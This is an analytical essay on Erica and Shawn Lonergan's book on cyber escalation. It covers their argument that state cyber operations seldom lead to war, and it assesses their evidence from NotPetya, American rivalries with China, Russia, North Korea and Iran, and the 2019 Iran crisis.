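# "Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace" by Erica and Shawn Lonergan: its argument, evidence and critics

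## What puzzle does the book set out to explain?

In *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* (Oxford University Press, March 2023), the American political scientists Erica D. Lonergan and Shawn W. Lonergan study state hacking and the risk of war. Governments have attacked one another's computer networks since the 1980s, and for much of that time officials and scholars have warned that one of these attacks would eventually start a war. The Lonergans try to explain why none has.

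Their answer is that cyber operations are poor tools for escalating a conflict because they are secret, hard to prepare, limited in the damage they do and often more useful for gathering intelligence. The same properties can make them useful for calming a crisis. The Lonergans allow a narrow set of exceptions for cyber operations that affect, or seem to affect, a rival's ability to fight, especially once a war has begun. The publisher's abstract of the chapter *Plausible Escalation Scenarios for the Future* (2023) describes these exceptions as hypothetical.

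Erica and Shawn Lonergan both earned doctorates in political science at Columbia University, taught at West Point and worked in the Cyber National Mission Force, a part of US Cyber Command that operates against foreign hackers. Shawn Lonergan also served in the National Security Agency's office of Tailored Access Operations, according to an author note reproduced by the bookseller Schweitzer Online. Both then worked for the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to develop a national cyber strategy. Erica Lonergan was later a lead writer of the Defense Department's 2023 cyber strategy, according to her Columbia SIPA profile, and she was still working on it when the book came out.

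The Lonergans know the work first-hand, but they also come from institutions with a stake in the answer. If cyber operations rarely escalate, Cyber Command can run more of them. Erica Lonergan drew that conclusion in *The Cyber-Escalation Fallacy*, a 2022 article for *Foreign Affairs*. She also drew a less welcome one, that the limits that keep cyber operations from escalating make them weak tools for coercion.

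### The view the authors oppose

In 2012 Leon Panetta, then US defense secretary, warned of a "cyber-Pearl Harbor". In the summer of 2021 President Biden said that if the United States ended up in a real shooting war with a major power, it would be because of a serious cyber breach. The academic consensus was similar for a long time. In Gambrill and Schroeder's *Assumptions and hypotheticals* (2022), a collection of expert views for the Atlantic Council, Erica Lonergan thought it had only recently begun to shift.

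The Lonergans identify four ideas that support this view. The one with the longest history in security studies is that offence has the advantage. Erica Lonergan explains it with a test from the political scientist Robert Jervis, which asks whether a state with one more dollar to spend on its security should buy offensive or defensive forces. If offensive forces are the better choice, conquest looks easy, rivals arm against each other, and each has a reason to strike first. Many experts believe that offence has this advantage in cyberspace. In January 2017 senior US intelligence and military leaders told Congress that in a future crisis both sides would have an incentive to strike first. The Lonergans call the assumption of a decisive offensive advantage highly problematic. Jervis's test is about relative cost, so an attacker's ability to get in isn't enough to show that offence has the advantage.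 Sceptics point out that an attack on a strategic target takes a great deal of time and skill and may still fail.

Another argument for expecting escalation is that military organisations tend to favour offence and have made cyberspace more dangerous by taking charge of it. The Lonergans are willing to grant that militaries have this preference, but they deny that it explains how states have actually behaved.

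Secrecy is a separate worry because a government that cannot tell who attacked it may blame the wrong country. A third party may even provoke a fight between two others on purpose, which scholars call catalytic escalation. This is plausible, since a group linked to the Chinese government posed as Iranian when it hacked Israeli targets in 2019 and 2020. States also have no shared understanding of which cyber attacks would justify which response, so one of them may cross a line without knowing it. The Lonergans think this last point is partly right.

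Martin Libicki, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, combined several of these worries in 2012. He argued that a crisis in cyberspace is harder to manage than a conventional crisis over equally important interests. His reasons were that the parties define critical thresholds differently, third parties join in and confuse attribution (establishing who carried out an attack), and commanders have less control over the people doing the hacking. Jason Healey, who later moderated the Lonergans' book talk at Columbia University, has a separate argument about deterrence. States ordinarily deter a rival by showing what they can do, but Healey thinks such a display in cyberspace is likely to make the rival overreact. In a 2016 speech he called cyber conflict "the most escalatory kind of conflict we have ever come across".

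If the prevailing view were right, hundreds of cyberattacks between states with long histories of crisis should have produced at least one war by now. The Lonergans consider three explanations for why they haven't: people may mean different things by escalation, escalation may still be coming, or the prevailing view may be wrong. They believe the third explanation is correct.

The Lonergans respond to the suggestion that their book is late by comparing cyber capabilities with nuclear weapons. No state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, and scholars still argue over whether deterrence worked or the world was lucky. States use cyber capabilities all the time, so there is a long record to learn from. This seems right for the kinds of operations in the record, most of which took place between states at peace. The record is much less useful for understanding an attack worse than any so far,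 or cyber operations in a war between major powers.

### What counts as escalation

The definition of escalation therefore matters a lot. For the Lonergans, escalation occurs when at least one party to a dispute crosses a threshold that it, its adversary or both consider important, changing the nature of the conflict and making war more likely or, if there is already a war, more severe. A state might do this by inflicting far more of the same kind of pain, introducing a new kind of weapon, or extending the fight to its enemy's homeland or allies. The threshold depends on people's perceptions, and the Lonergans think no technology is escalatory in itself, with the possible exception of nuclear weapons.

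By this definition, a thousand intrusions a week are not escalation if neither government thinks the relationship has changed. Neither is tit-for-tat retaliation in which each side responds at roughly the level of the last attack.

Escalation is deliberate when a state intends to escalate. Herman Kahn, the Cold War strategist, pictured deliberate escalation as a ladder, on which a state with the upper hand at every rung could force its opponent to give way. Escalation is inadvertent when a state intends an act but does not foresee how its adversary will take it, usually because the act crosses a line that matters to the adversary but looked insignificant to the state that crossed it. For example, a state might break into a rival's missile-warning network only to read the traffic, and the rival might take this for the start of an attack. If an operator released malicious code by mistake, any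 escalation that followed would not count as inadvertent, because nobody intended the act. Few scholars still believe that states can climb Kahn's ladder under control, so the Lonergans concentrate on inadvertent escalation.

The Lonergans define an offensive cyber operation as one that causes some effect on a network or system, such as disruption or destruction. They call breaking in to collect information cyber exploitation, and count it as part of an offensive operation only if an attack follows. Other scholars draw the line differently, and Herbert Lin includes exploitation. The Lonergans separate the two because states tacitly accept spying and international law does not clearly forbid it. In the SolarWinds breach, Russian hackers went through a software supplier to reach a huge amount of government and corporate data. Senior US officials described the breach as an act of war, but it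 was not an offensive cyber operation under the Lonergans' definition.

That line is harder to draw in practice. Before causing any damage, an attacker has to study the target, find a flaw, gain access and plant code, and a spy does much the same. A defender who discovers an intruder at that stage may be unable to tell whether it is a spy or an attacker. To their credit, the Lonergans do not use the definition to exclude espionage from the evidence. According to the publisher's abstract, *Patterns of Escalation in Cyberspace* (2023), their chapter on American rivalries, separately examines whether spying campaigns cause escalation.

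### NotPetya

The Lonergans' leading example is NotPetya, destructive malware that Russia released in 2017, reportedly using EternalBlue, a hacking tool leaked from the National Security Agency. It spread around the world, hit multinational companies including Maersk, Merck and FedEx, and did about $10 billion in damage. The Lonergans call it the most destructive cyber attack in history. Because it also hit some of the strongest cyber powers and came from their longstanding adversary, it was a prime candidate to cause escalation.

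The response to NotPetya was slow and mild. In February 2018 seven allied states (the United States, the United Kingdom, Denmark, Lithuania, Estonia, Canada and Australia) publicly blamed Russia. Rob Joyce, the White House's cybersecurity chief, promised at the Munich Security Conference that the United States would work to penalize Russia. In March the US Treasury sanctioned a limited number of people for NotPetya, interference in the 2016 election and intrusions into the American power grid together. The Lonergans date the malware to the spring of 2017 and put the wait for attribution at nearly a year. It broke out on 27 June, so the wait was under eight months, which is still long. They concede that governments may also have retaliated in secret, but no apparent escalatory spiral followed.

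By their definition, NotPetya was enormously harmful but not escalatory. The timing probably helped prevent escalation. Michael Fischerkeller, a strategist who contributed to the collection by Gambrill and Schroeder, thinks that NATO members might treat an attack on this scale as a costly accident if they weren't in a military crisis with Russia. During such a crisis, he argues, they would be more inclined to invoke Article 5, the alliance's collective-defence clause. NotPetya is good evidence of what governments will tolerate in ordinary times, but it doesn't show how they would have responded to the same malware during a crisis.

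### Does the definition do too much of the work?

Anyone who takes escalation to mean that attacks have grown more frequent and bolder over the years can find plenty of it in the same history, and the Lonergans have not refuted that view. A test that looks for thresholds would make it very hard to detect gradual escalation, in which each attack goes slightly further than the last and no single one changes the relationship. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, accept that there is strong evidence against escalation in the narrower sense of a larger, traditional conflict, and ask when that might change. In that narrower sense, the two camps are closer than the Lonergans' account of the conventional wisdom suggests.

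The Lonergans' definition of escalation also differs from the way they apply it. Read literally, half of the definition is easy to meet, because it requires only that one party believe somebody has crossed a line. Officials who call an intrusion an act of war presumably believe this, or want others to think they do. The other half requires that war became more likely, which nobody can observe directly. In practice, the Lonergans rely on evidence of responses, mainly whether the victim used force.

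*Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* goes too far in stating that no cyber attack has yet led a state to respond with military force. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building that it said housed Hamas hackers. Erica Lonergan's curriculum vitae (2023) lists a newspaper article she wrote about the strike with the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider, under a title that dismisses it as no big deal. The book's definition of escalation would explain the dismissal, because Israel and Hamas were already trading rockets and air strikes that weekend and one more strike hardly changed the nature of the fight. The strike was still a use of military force, however, and the book's statement doesn't allow for it.

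Still, Panetta and Biden were talking about war. A definition tied to war is the right one for testing what they said.

### The evidence they started from

The Lonergans had made a version of their case in a 2019 article, and other researchers had reached similar conclusions. Brandon Valeriano, Benjamin Jensen and Ryan Maness had surveyed cyber incidents between rival states from 2000 to 2014. They found that rivals tended to respond only to lower-level incidents, and in ways that checked the intrusion without seeking dominance. Incidents became more common over those years, but the growth came from espionage and disruption rather than the more damaging operations that many people fear. Valeriano and Jensen later examined data through 2016 for the Cato Institute and again found restraint, with attacks neither provoking nor deterring further attacks.

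Such data can include only what has become public, so they miss most secret retaliation. In a review roundtable for H-Diplo/ISSF, Jon Lindsay criticized an earlier book by Valeriano and Maness for restricting its cases to states that were already rivals. This restriction probably does little harm to the study of escalation, since one would expect escalation to appear first between rivals.

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider (2019) ran a survey experiment to test whether Americans judge an attack only by its effects or also by its means. Respondents were less willing to support military force in response to a cyber attack than to a physical one, even when the effects were comparable. Kreps and Schneider take this as a sign of a "firebreak", Bernard Brodie's term for the perceived difference in kind between nuclear and other weapons. The finding supports the Lonergans' conclusion, but for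 a somewhat different reason. The Lonergans attribute much of the restraint to the limited harm that cyber attacks do, whereas these respondents were more restrained even when the harm was roughly equal.

In *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?*, Jensen and Valeriano (2019) worked with the polling firm YouGov to survey 1,000 adults each in the United States, Russia and Israel. Respondents were given an invented crisis between Green and Purple, two nuclear-armed rivals with a territorial dispute. The researchers varied whether the crisis began with a cyber incident and whether respondents had cyber options for their reply. Even where attitudes were more aggressive, people tended not to choose a military response if they could harm the rival through cyberspace.

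Schneider's study of war games held between 2011 and 2016, which Jensen and Valeriano also describe, is closer than evidence about ordinary citizens to how decisions on war are made, because the players included government officials. The players used offensive cyber capabilities only after conventional strikes had begun, and they worried that using them would raise the risk of nuclear escalation. If officials reason this way outside the games, some of the calm that the Lonergans want to explain may come from the belief they are trying to correct, that cyber operations lead to escalation.

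## Why would cyber operations rarely escalate, and when might they?

The Lonergans' explanation starts with what it takes to carry out a cyber attack. They first set it out in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019), which Erica Lonergan published under the name Borghard in Strategic Studies Quarterly, a journal of the US Air Force's Air University. They argued that a state wanting to escalate through cyberspace may have no suitable option when it needs one, and that any option it has may do too little damage. They also argued that using such an option has drawbacks for the attacker, and that few cyber attacks do enough harm to make the victim respond with military force. The book reorganises this argument around four attributes of cyber operations: their secrecy, the time and skill they take, the limited harm they do, and their close connection to spying.

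The Lonergans argue that the technical attributes of cyber operations narrow a leader's options and slow a crisis down. They accept that a leader's decision also depends on the interests at stake, attitudes to risk and errors of judgement.

### Secrecy and deniability

Attackers need secrecy because a defender who notices them can patch the flaw they used and shut them out. They also hide their identity for political reasons. A government may route an attack through servers in other countries or use proxies, who are hackers outside the government working for it or with its approval.

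The victim then has to work out who was responsible and become confident enough to act. If it wants support from allies or its own public, it must also decide how much secret intelligence to reveal. These steps slow the crisis down, which matters because much of the danger in a crisis comes from time pressure. Lonergan calls the result "breathing room" in her contribution to Gambrill and Schroeder's collection.

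The time it takes to attribute a cyber operation creates a pause only if the victim waits for the evidence. During a confrontation between two rivals, suspicion will fall on the obvious culprit within hours, and a government under pressure may not wait for its analysts. The Lonergans accept that quick and confident attribution removes the pause.

### Time, skill and access

Most of the work in a cyber attack is preparation, which is slow even though the code may run in an instant. Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the National Security Agency, has said that planners at US Cyber Command in 2009 and 2010 thought the first 90 percent of the work, finding the target and getting a fix on it, was the same for reconnaissance, defence and attack.

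Cheap ways of gaining access tend to fail against the most important targets. Many military and industrial networks are not connected to the internet, so a fraudulent email cannot reach them. An attacker may have to tamper with equipment before it is delivered or send someone to the site. Sending a person is the most reliable method but also the riskiest and most expensive.

Malware is also much less versatile than a bomb, which can destroy either an aircraft hangar or a hospital. WannaCry, ransomware that the United States and Britain blamed on North Korea, hit hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017, but almost all of them ran Windows 7. The Stuxnet malware spread to computers around the world but did physical damage only to uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, because its makers had reportedly written it for a specific model of Siemens controller.

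Access doesn't last, either. General Paul Nakasone, then head of Cyber Command, said in a 2019 interview that a guided bomb might be good for five to fifteen years, whereas his command's cyber tools rarely lasted six months. A routine software update can cut off access that took a team months to gain.

In a crisis, a state may not have access to any target important enough for an attack on it to count as escalation. If the two sides do exchange attacks, each attack exposes the attacker's tools and prompts the other side to patch its systems, so both have to pause to rebuild their capabilities. The Lonergans think these pauses give leaders time to consider alternatives and communicate their intentions.

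An obvious objection is that states know all this and prepare in advance. In 2018, reports described Russian malware in American critical infrastructure. Borghard and Lonergan agree that such dormant access almost certainly exists, but reply that defenders may find it before a crisis, and that even if they don't, the attacker will struggle to keep going after the opening moves. This is a good answer to the fear of prolonged escalation, but a weaker one to the fear of a single well-prepared opening attack, which is what Panetta's "cyber-Pearl Harbor" described.

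### Limited harm

Cyber attacks work on data, so their effects are usually temporary unless they destroy data that nobody has backed up. The 2015 attack on Ukrainian power companies, the first known attack of its kind on a country's grid, cut off 225,000 customers, but only for several hours. When the Lonergans wrote their article in 2019, no one had been reported killed as a direct result of a cyber attack in more than thirty years.

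For a worse case, the Lonergans turn to Hurricane Sandy, which left over 8.5 million people on the American east coast without power in 2012, many of them for weeks. The storm directly or indirectly killed 159 people in the United States, about 50 of them because of the long power cuts. The Lonergans infer that a cyber attack causing a blackout on that scale might kill a similar number, far fewer than even a limited military operation could.

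A victim that has suffered little has little reason to escalate. If it retaliates in cyberspace, its own attack will probably do little harm too, so the other side has little reason to escalate either. And without the violence of a bombing or a terrorist attack, the public is less likely to demand war.

Hurricane Sandy gives a sense of scale, but people do not react to a storm as they would to a foreign government that deliberately killed fifty of their fellow citizens. The Lonergans also acknowledge that states may count losses differently.

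### The intelligence an attacker gives up

A government can use the same access to a rival's network for spying or for an attack. It can read the rival's traffic for years if nobody notices, but if it damages the network, the rival will investigate, find the way in and close it. Borghard and Lonergan say that cyber operations therefore have a "use it and lose it" quality.

A state that attacks a rival's network can lose a valuable source of intelligence. Gathering the intelligence for an attack may take a hundred times as much time and effort as the attack itself, and the great majority of known state operations are for espionage, which suggests that governments value the information highly. A commander who wants to switch off a rival's network has to weigh the damage against what the intelligence agencies are learning from it, and it is often better to keep spying.

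The same fact can also encourage attacks, because a state that expects to lose its access soon has a reason to use it before then. The Lonergans concede that this can happen when the stakes are high. The incentive is likely to be strongest at the outbreak of a war, when both sides start searching and disconnecting their networks. Access that might have provided intelligence for years may then be useful only for an immediate attack.

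### Wanting to escalate and being able to

The Lonergans turn these attributes into a set of scenarios by asking whether a state wants to escalate and whether it can do so by cyber means when it needs to. If both are true, the state may escalate deliberately, but the Lonergans expect this to be rare.

A state that wants to escalate but lacks the right access may attack whatever it can reach, which the Lonergans call failed escalation. If the stakes are high enough, it may instead turn to cross-domain escalation, giving up on cyber operations and using other means, above all military force.

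A government with loose control over its hackers may escalate inadvertently. Proxies may have their own motives, and a military unit with too much freedom may go further than its leaders would have allowed. Counting this as inadvertent escalation stretches the book's definition a little, because the government didn't intend the act, although the people who carried it out did.

In an invented case, hackers working for a country called Norland have shut the main port of its neighbour, Sudria, for three days. Sudria's president wants to do comparable damage to Norland's railways within 48 hours, but her cyber command has never broken into the railway network.

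Her cyber command can't gain that access in two days, but it can flood public websites with traffic, which doesn't require getting inside them. It takes the railway's ticketing site offline for an afternoon while the trains keep running, so the president's attempt to escalate fails.

If she is angry enough, she might instead order an air strike on the building where Norland's hackers work. That would be cross-domain escalation, caused partly by her lack of a cyber option.

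Suppose she decides to do nothing for now, but a group of nationalist hackers whom her security service tolerates uses its existing access to Norland's hospitals to wipe their records. Sudria has then escalated inadvertently, because Norland assumes that she gave the order and retaliates much more severely.

For Sudria's president to escalate deliberately in cyberspace, the story would have to change so that her spies were already inside the railway network, perhaps reading the schedules of military trains. She could then stop the trains, but she would lose her best information about Norland's troop movements. If she stopped them anyway and Norland regarded this as crossing an important line, she would have escalated deliberately.

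Finally, she could take a few weeks to confirm who was responsible, impose sanctions and take no further action. The Lonergans think real governments usually do something like this.

The example also suggests that the four attributes don't contribute equally to the theory. Without access, the president can't escalate in cyberspace, but she can still use her air force. An air strike is unlikely because losing a port for three days isn't worth a war. The limited harm that cyber attacks do must therefore explain most of the absence of war, while the difficulty of attacking mainly explains the absence of escalation within cyberspace. Borghard and Lonergan come close to saying this. They see the greatest danger where the stakes are high and a state that wants to escalate has no good cyber option, and they expect such cases to be rare because a single cyber incident seldom does enough harm.

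Besides Israel's strike on Hamas, the 2019 article listed another use of force against hackers, the American drone campaign against Islamic State in 2015. It played down both cases because the force was limited and the targets, not being states, had little capacity to escalate in return. That is reasonable, but the Lonergans had still identified two exceptions to the book's unqualified statement four years before they made it.

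### When an operation threatens a country's ability to fight

The 2019 article ended with a call for research on more specific scenarios, including those before, during and after a war between great powers, which Chapter 7 of the book takes up. The reasoning above assumes that a cyber attack does limited harm. That is much less certain if the target is a missile unit or a network that warns of an attack, because the harm then includes whatever the victim can no longer prevent.

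*Plausible Escalation Scenarios for the Future* draws on the older idea of a window of vulnerability, a period when a state believes it will soon become weaker. Such a state may prefer to fight now rather than later, even if it didn't want a war.

The Lonergans sort the possibilities in a two-by-two table, by timing and target. An operation can take place in the lead-up to a war or during it, and can be aimed at either offensive and nuclear forces or defensive systems and the networks used for surveillance and communication.

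Before a war, the main danger is that a state mistakes an intrusion for the first step of an attack. A military that plans to fight by blinding its enemy first makes this mistake more likely, because its rival knows the plan. Once war has begun, each side already knows the other is hostile, and the danger is that a cyber operation seems to be changing the balance on the battlefield. Leaders are also more likely to have delegated decisions to lower-level commanders, who have less time to find out what has happened.

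The book describes two ways such fears could lead to escalation. In the first, "use it or lose it", a state uses a weapon because it believes it is about to lose the weapon or the ability to command it. For example, a commander who finds malicious code in a missile battery's launch system might fire before the code takes effect. In the second, escalation by other means, a state responds to the loss of one capability with a different kind of force. For example, a country whose radars have stopped working might bomb the airfields it can no longer watch.

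In *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, Buchanan and Cunningham (2020) studied how this problem could arise before a war, when discovering an intrusion could lead a state to use force first. They chose a crisis between the United States and China, such as one over Taiwan, because if cyber technology independently affects the decision to use force, the effect should be most likely to appear there. In calmer times, political considerations might hide it.

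The Lonergans think only a narrow range of cases is dangerous. For an operation to cause escalation, the victim has to notice it at the critical time, attribute it with confidence and believe that it seriously affects the victim's own forces. The attacker also has to overcome the usual difficulties of getting into the target's systems. *Plausible Escalation Scenarios for the Future* therefore warns against overly pessimistic conclusions.

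### Nuclear command

The stakes are highest for nuclear command and control, the people, networks and procedures through which leaders receive warning of an attack and order or withhold a nuclear response. Erica Lonergan and Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist at Columbia, discussed these systems in *Cyber Signaling and Nuclear Deterrence*, published in War on the Rocks early in Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Separation from other networks used to give the systems some protection, but they are becoming more digital. The Nuclear Threat Initiative found in 2020 that almost nine in ten planned nuclear modernisation programmes included some new digital components.

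Lonergan and Yarhi-Milo describe several reasons to worry about cyber operations against nuclear systems. In war games run by Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Schaffer, players were likely to use their cyber exploits against an adversary's nuclear systems. Such attacks could encourage a state to delegate launch authority in advance or to automate its response. James Acton has pointed out that spies are also hard to tell from attackers in nuclear networks, and that a state that mistook spying for an attack could use its nuclear weapons for fear of losing them.

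They nevertheless consider nuclear escalation from a secret operation unlikely. Nuclear systems are hard to break into, a state that succeeds will try to stay hidden, and a victim that finds the intruder will usually face only temporary, non-physical effects. The last argument is the least convincing. A missile can travel between continents in about half an hour, so even a temporary loss of early warning, lasting a few hours, could be long enough for a country to lose a nuclear war. The argument from secrecy also has a problem, because defenders search hardest during a crisis, when a discovery would do the most harm.

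Lonergan and Yarhi-Milo worry more about an operation that a government wants its rival to see. Some American officials like the idea of using cyber attacks to demonstrate resolve. If the United States did this to Russia's nuclear command, it would give up the protection of secrecy and would have to cause a noticeable effect to be credible. In its 2020 nuclear policy, Russia reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if an adversary attacked sites on which its nuclear response depended, and Russian experts widely understood this to include cyber attacks. Even if Russia didn't go that far, it might disperse its forces or make warheads ready, which would raise the risk of an accident. The book's case for using cyber operations to calm a crisis does not apply here, because it relies on ambiguity and a nuclear crisis calls for clarity.

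### What the Lonergans advise

Borghard and Lonergan had already argued in 2019 that the United States could safely be more assertive in cyberspace. They cited Cyber Command's operation to take the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm, offline around the 2018 midterm elections. The operation did not lead to an escalatory spiral. They described this evidence as limited, and it comes from only one operation against a target of little military value.

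The book's other recommendations are about the exceptions. The Lonergans want governments to make their thresholds clearer, partly by working out which kinds of cyber operation would call for which kinds of response. A rival is less likely to cross a line by mistake if it knows where the line is. But it may also learn from a precise threshold how much it can get away with, and the threshold can commit a government to a response it later regrets. In War on the Rocks, Lonergan and Yarhi-Milo suggest that a state should instead announce what it will not do. For example, they wanted the Biden administration to tell Russia that the United States would not disrupt early-warning satellites during the war in Ukraine.

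The Lonergans also want better channels for governments to explain themselves. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use their Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, created for arms control, to communicate about cyber incidents. Such a channel would let a government ask about malware in its networks before acting on a guess, but it could not make the answer believable, since a spy and an attacker would both deny planning an attack. Military planners would also need to coordinate with diplomats so that cyber operations didn't contradict what the diplomats were telling the other side.

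Finally, the Lonergans advise the United States to make its weapons and nuclear command systems more resilient, and to include cyber attacks on them in exercises and war games. Commanders who are confident that their missiles will keep working have less reason to fire them early. Unlike hotlines or promises of restraint, these measures don't require the United States to trust a rival or secure its cooperation. Erica Lonergan had written about cyber threats to conventional and nuclear deterrence in 2021 with Mark Montgomery, the former executive director of the Solarium Commission.

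## What do the rivalries and crises in the book show?

The Lonergans test their theory first on long rivalries, to see whether years of hacking lead to escalation, and then on international crises, where war is already possible.

### Four American rivalries

For the chapter on rivalries, the Lonergans combined several existing collections of cyber incidents into a dataset covering August 2005 to May 2020. They used it to study how pairs of rival states treated each other over time, concentrating on the pairs that seemed most likely to escalate. They then traced in detail the United States' exchanges with China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

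According to the abstract of *Patterns of Escalation in Cyberspace*, the record of these rivalries gives little support to the idea that spying causes escalation. One reason to expect escalation between the United States and China or Russia was that their large spying campaigns might create a security dilemma, in which each state's efforts to protect itself frighten the other into doing more. The United States was more willing to use cyber operations against North Korea and Iran, which are much weaker and against which it might have felt free to escalate, but the Lonergans don't consider any of this activity escalatory.

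All four cases involve the United States, which limits how far the result generalizes. A state that hacks the strongest military power in the world has good reason to avoid provoking it. The United States can also punish a rival through its courts and its control of the dollar, which most governments can't do. Two neighbours with a disputed border and fewer such options might behave differently.

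The dispute with China was mainly about the theft of trade secrets from American companies. President Obama raised it with Xi Jinping in June 2013. In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers, and in September 2015, with the United States threatening sanctions, the two presidents agreed that neither government would steal commercial secrets by hacking. The Trump administration later cited Chinese hacking among its reasons for the tariffs of 2018. In five years the American response had gone from diplomacy to indictments to economic measures, without military action. The United States responded even more mildly to ordinary spying. Hackers linked to China took the records of about 21.5 million people from the federal personnel office, and the Obama administration imposed no public penalty. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said that American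 spies would have done the same given the chance.

Russia's interference in the 2016 election was a more direct provocation. The US government publicly blamed Russia on 7 October, after hackers stole and leaked Democratic Party emails, but waited until 29 December to expel 35 Russian officials and impose sanctions. American officials considered retaliating in cyberspace. The Lonergans treat the limited response as a sign that the US calibrated its actions carefully.

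The power grids are a harder case for the book's argument. Russian hackers had already broken into the American grid when the *New York Times* reported, in June 2019, that the United States was placing malicious code in Russia's. The Lonergans find that the escalation many people feared largely did not happen. That is true so far, but each side has apparently gained the means to do something worse, and it is unknown how either would use them in a crisis.

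In November 2014 North Korean hackers wiped computers at Sony Pictures and published its emails, apparently because the studio had made a comedy about killing Kim Jong Un. The FBI named North Korea on 19 December, and Obama promised a proportional response. North Korea's internet connection failed for several hours later that month, but the United States never claimed responsibility. On 2 January Obama imposed sanctions on ten officials and three organisations. The limited harm explains this restraint better than slow attribution does, because the government was confident of the culprit within a month.

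The exchange with Iran comes closest to a counterexample. After Stuxnet had destroyed centrifuges at Natanz, Iranian hackers flooded the websites of American banks with traffic, and in August 2012 malware wiped tens of thousands of computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. American officials blamed Iran for that too. The United States indicted seven Iranians for the bank attacks in 2016, after it had negotiated a nuclear deal with their government. The Lonergans see limited cyber attacks alongside diplomacy and sanctions. Under their definition, however, a state can escalate by carrying a fight to its enemy's homeland or allies, and Iran seems to have done both. They could reply that none of this made war more likely, which is probably right, since the two governments were soon negotiating. Whether the case counts as escalation still depends on how one applies the definition.

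### Why a weak weapon might calm a crisis

A government in a crisis often wants to show resolve without starting a war. The Lonergans think a cyber operation can help it do that. They made this case in a February 2022 article in the journal *Security Studies*, "Cyber Operations, Accommodative Signaling, and the De-Escalation of International Crises", and developed it in the book.

An accommodative signal combines some resolve with visible restraint, leaving the other side room to step back. Erica Lonergan explains how this works in *Exploring the Cyber Dimension of the Current U.S.-Iran Crisis*, an article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative. A president who orders a cyber attack can say that he has acted and applied military power directly to the state responsible. But the attack does far less damage than a bombing and doesn't directly kill anyone. It is also less visible to the public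 in the target country, so leaders there can absorb it without seeming weak.

The same limits make cyber operations poor tools of coercion. A threat works only if the target fears the consequences of ignoring it, and cyber attacks rarely do enough damage. A government also can't make the threat more convincing by describing the attack in advance, because the target could then find and fix the flaw it relies on.

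The Lonergans also suggest that a state could reassure a rival by revealing how an operation works, for example by showing that the malware has a kill switch. This would help if the rival feared that the malware was spreading out of control. But the state would have to give up some secrecy, and the rival would have to believe what it was told.

Secrecy causes a more general problem for the argument. An operation that nobody hears about can't satisfy a president's supporters, and if the rival doesn't notice it, or blames someone else, it can't signal anything. Officials can solve this by leaking it, but then the rival's public may hear of it too. The Lonergans' argument works best for an operation that everyone suspects but the target's leaders can still deny.

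### The Strait of Hormuz in 2019

The book's main example is the 2019 crisis between the United States and Iran. In May and June, attacks damaged oil tankers near the Strait of Hormuz, and the United States blamed Iran. On 20 June Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. The next day President Trump revealed that he had approved air strikes in response and then called them off ten minutes before they were due. He said a general had told him the strikes would kill 150 people.

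Reports soon followed that the United States had attacked Iran in cyberspace instead. According to Erica Lonergan, the attack hit a database Iran used to choose which tankers to target. The US government did not claim responsibility, but unnamed officials told reporters that the operation would "demonstrate strength" and "impose costs". Lonergan thinks the officials spoke to make sure Iran received the message.

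Iran's response fits this account reasonably well. Its telecommunications minister said the Americans had tried hard but had not carried out a successful attack. A government can't easily make that claim about a missile site that has been bombed. By denying that the attack had succeeded, Iran's leaders also avoided having to explain why they weren't retaliating.

The choice of targets fits the book's argument less well. In *How cyber operations can help manage crisis escalation with Iran* (2019), published four days after Trump's announcement, Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen described two covert operations, apparently meant to disable missile sites and Iran's military command and control. They also saw the operations as a way to avoid choosing between killing people and backing down. But the Lonergans consider missile forces and command networks the most dangerous targets. If those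 early reports were right, the United States tried to calm a crisis with the kind of operation the book warns about, and Iran might have mistaken it for the start of the air campaign that Trump had just called off.

It is also unclear whether the cyber attack replaced the air strikes. Trump said that he cancelled them because of the expected deaths, not because he had found a better option. American newspapers reported that the cyber operation had been in preparation for weeks or months, so it might have gone ahead even if he had not cancelled the strikes. The long preparation does support the Lonergans' point about access. The United States could use a cyber attack that week only because its hackers had started work well before Iran shot down the drone.

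The calm did not last long. Iran seized a British-flagged tanker in July. In September drones and missiles hit Saudi oil facilities, and the United States blamed Iran. In January 2020 an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. The cyber attack may have helped the American and Iranian governments get through a dangerous week in June, but they came much closer to war six months later.

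### The other crises

The Lonergans catalogue a set of crises that featured cyber operations and examine three others closely: those between China and Japan, Russia and Turkey, and the United States and North Korea. They acknowledge that secrecy and doubtful attribution make claims about signals hard to test. They find that the operations that look accommodative tend to affect many people but only briefly, do little damage and have no clear culprit. Cyber operations in these crises conveyed less resolve than military strikes would have, and were far less likely to make the crisis worse.

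The Lonergans also observe that states with cyber capabilities don't always use them in a crisis, and infer that a state that does use them may be choosing to send a message. That is possible, but the state may just have happened to have access to a suitable target. According to their own theory, such access often determines whether a state can act.

The 2015 crisis between Turkey and Russia shows how hard it can be to tell whether a cyberattack is a signal from a government. Turkey shot down a Russian warplane near the Syrian border in November, and the next month a flood of traffic disrupted many Turkish websites. Many people suspected Russia, but the hacker group Anonymous claimed the attack. The disruption was widespread, temporary and ambiguous, which fits the Lonergans' description of an accommodative signal but also fits an attack by activists who had no interest in the crisis.

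### Cyber attacks instead of strikes, or alongside them

Economists call two goods substitutes if people use one in place of the other, like tea and coffee, and complements if people use both together, like printers and ink. On the usual reading, the United States used a cyber attack as a substitute for an air strike in 2019. In February 2024 it used the two as complements.

In January 2024, a drone attack by an Iranian-backed militia killed three American soldiers in Jordan and injured dozens of others. The Biden administration responded with several days of strikes on Iranian-linked targets in Iraq, Syria and Yemen. It also imposed sanctions and, according to officials who spoke to the *New York Times*, carried out cyber operations against Iranian targets. The officials gave no details, but NBC News later reported that the target was an Iranian military ship collecting intelligence on cargo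 vessels.

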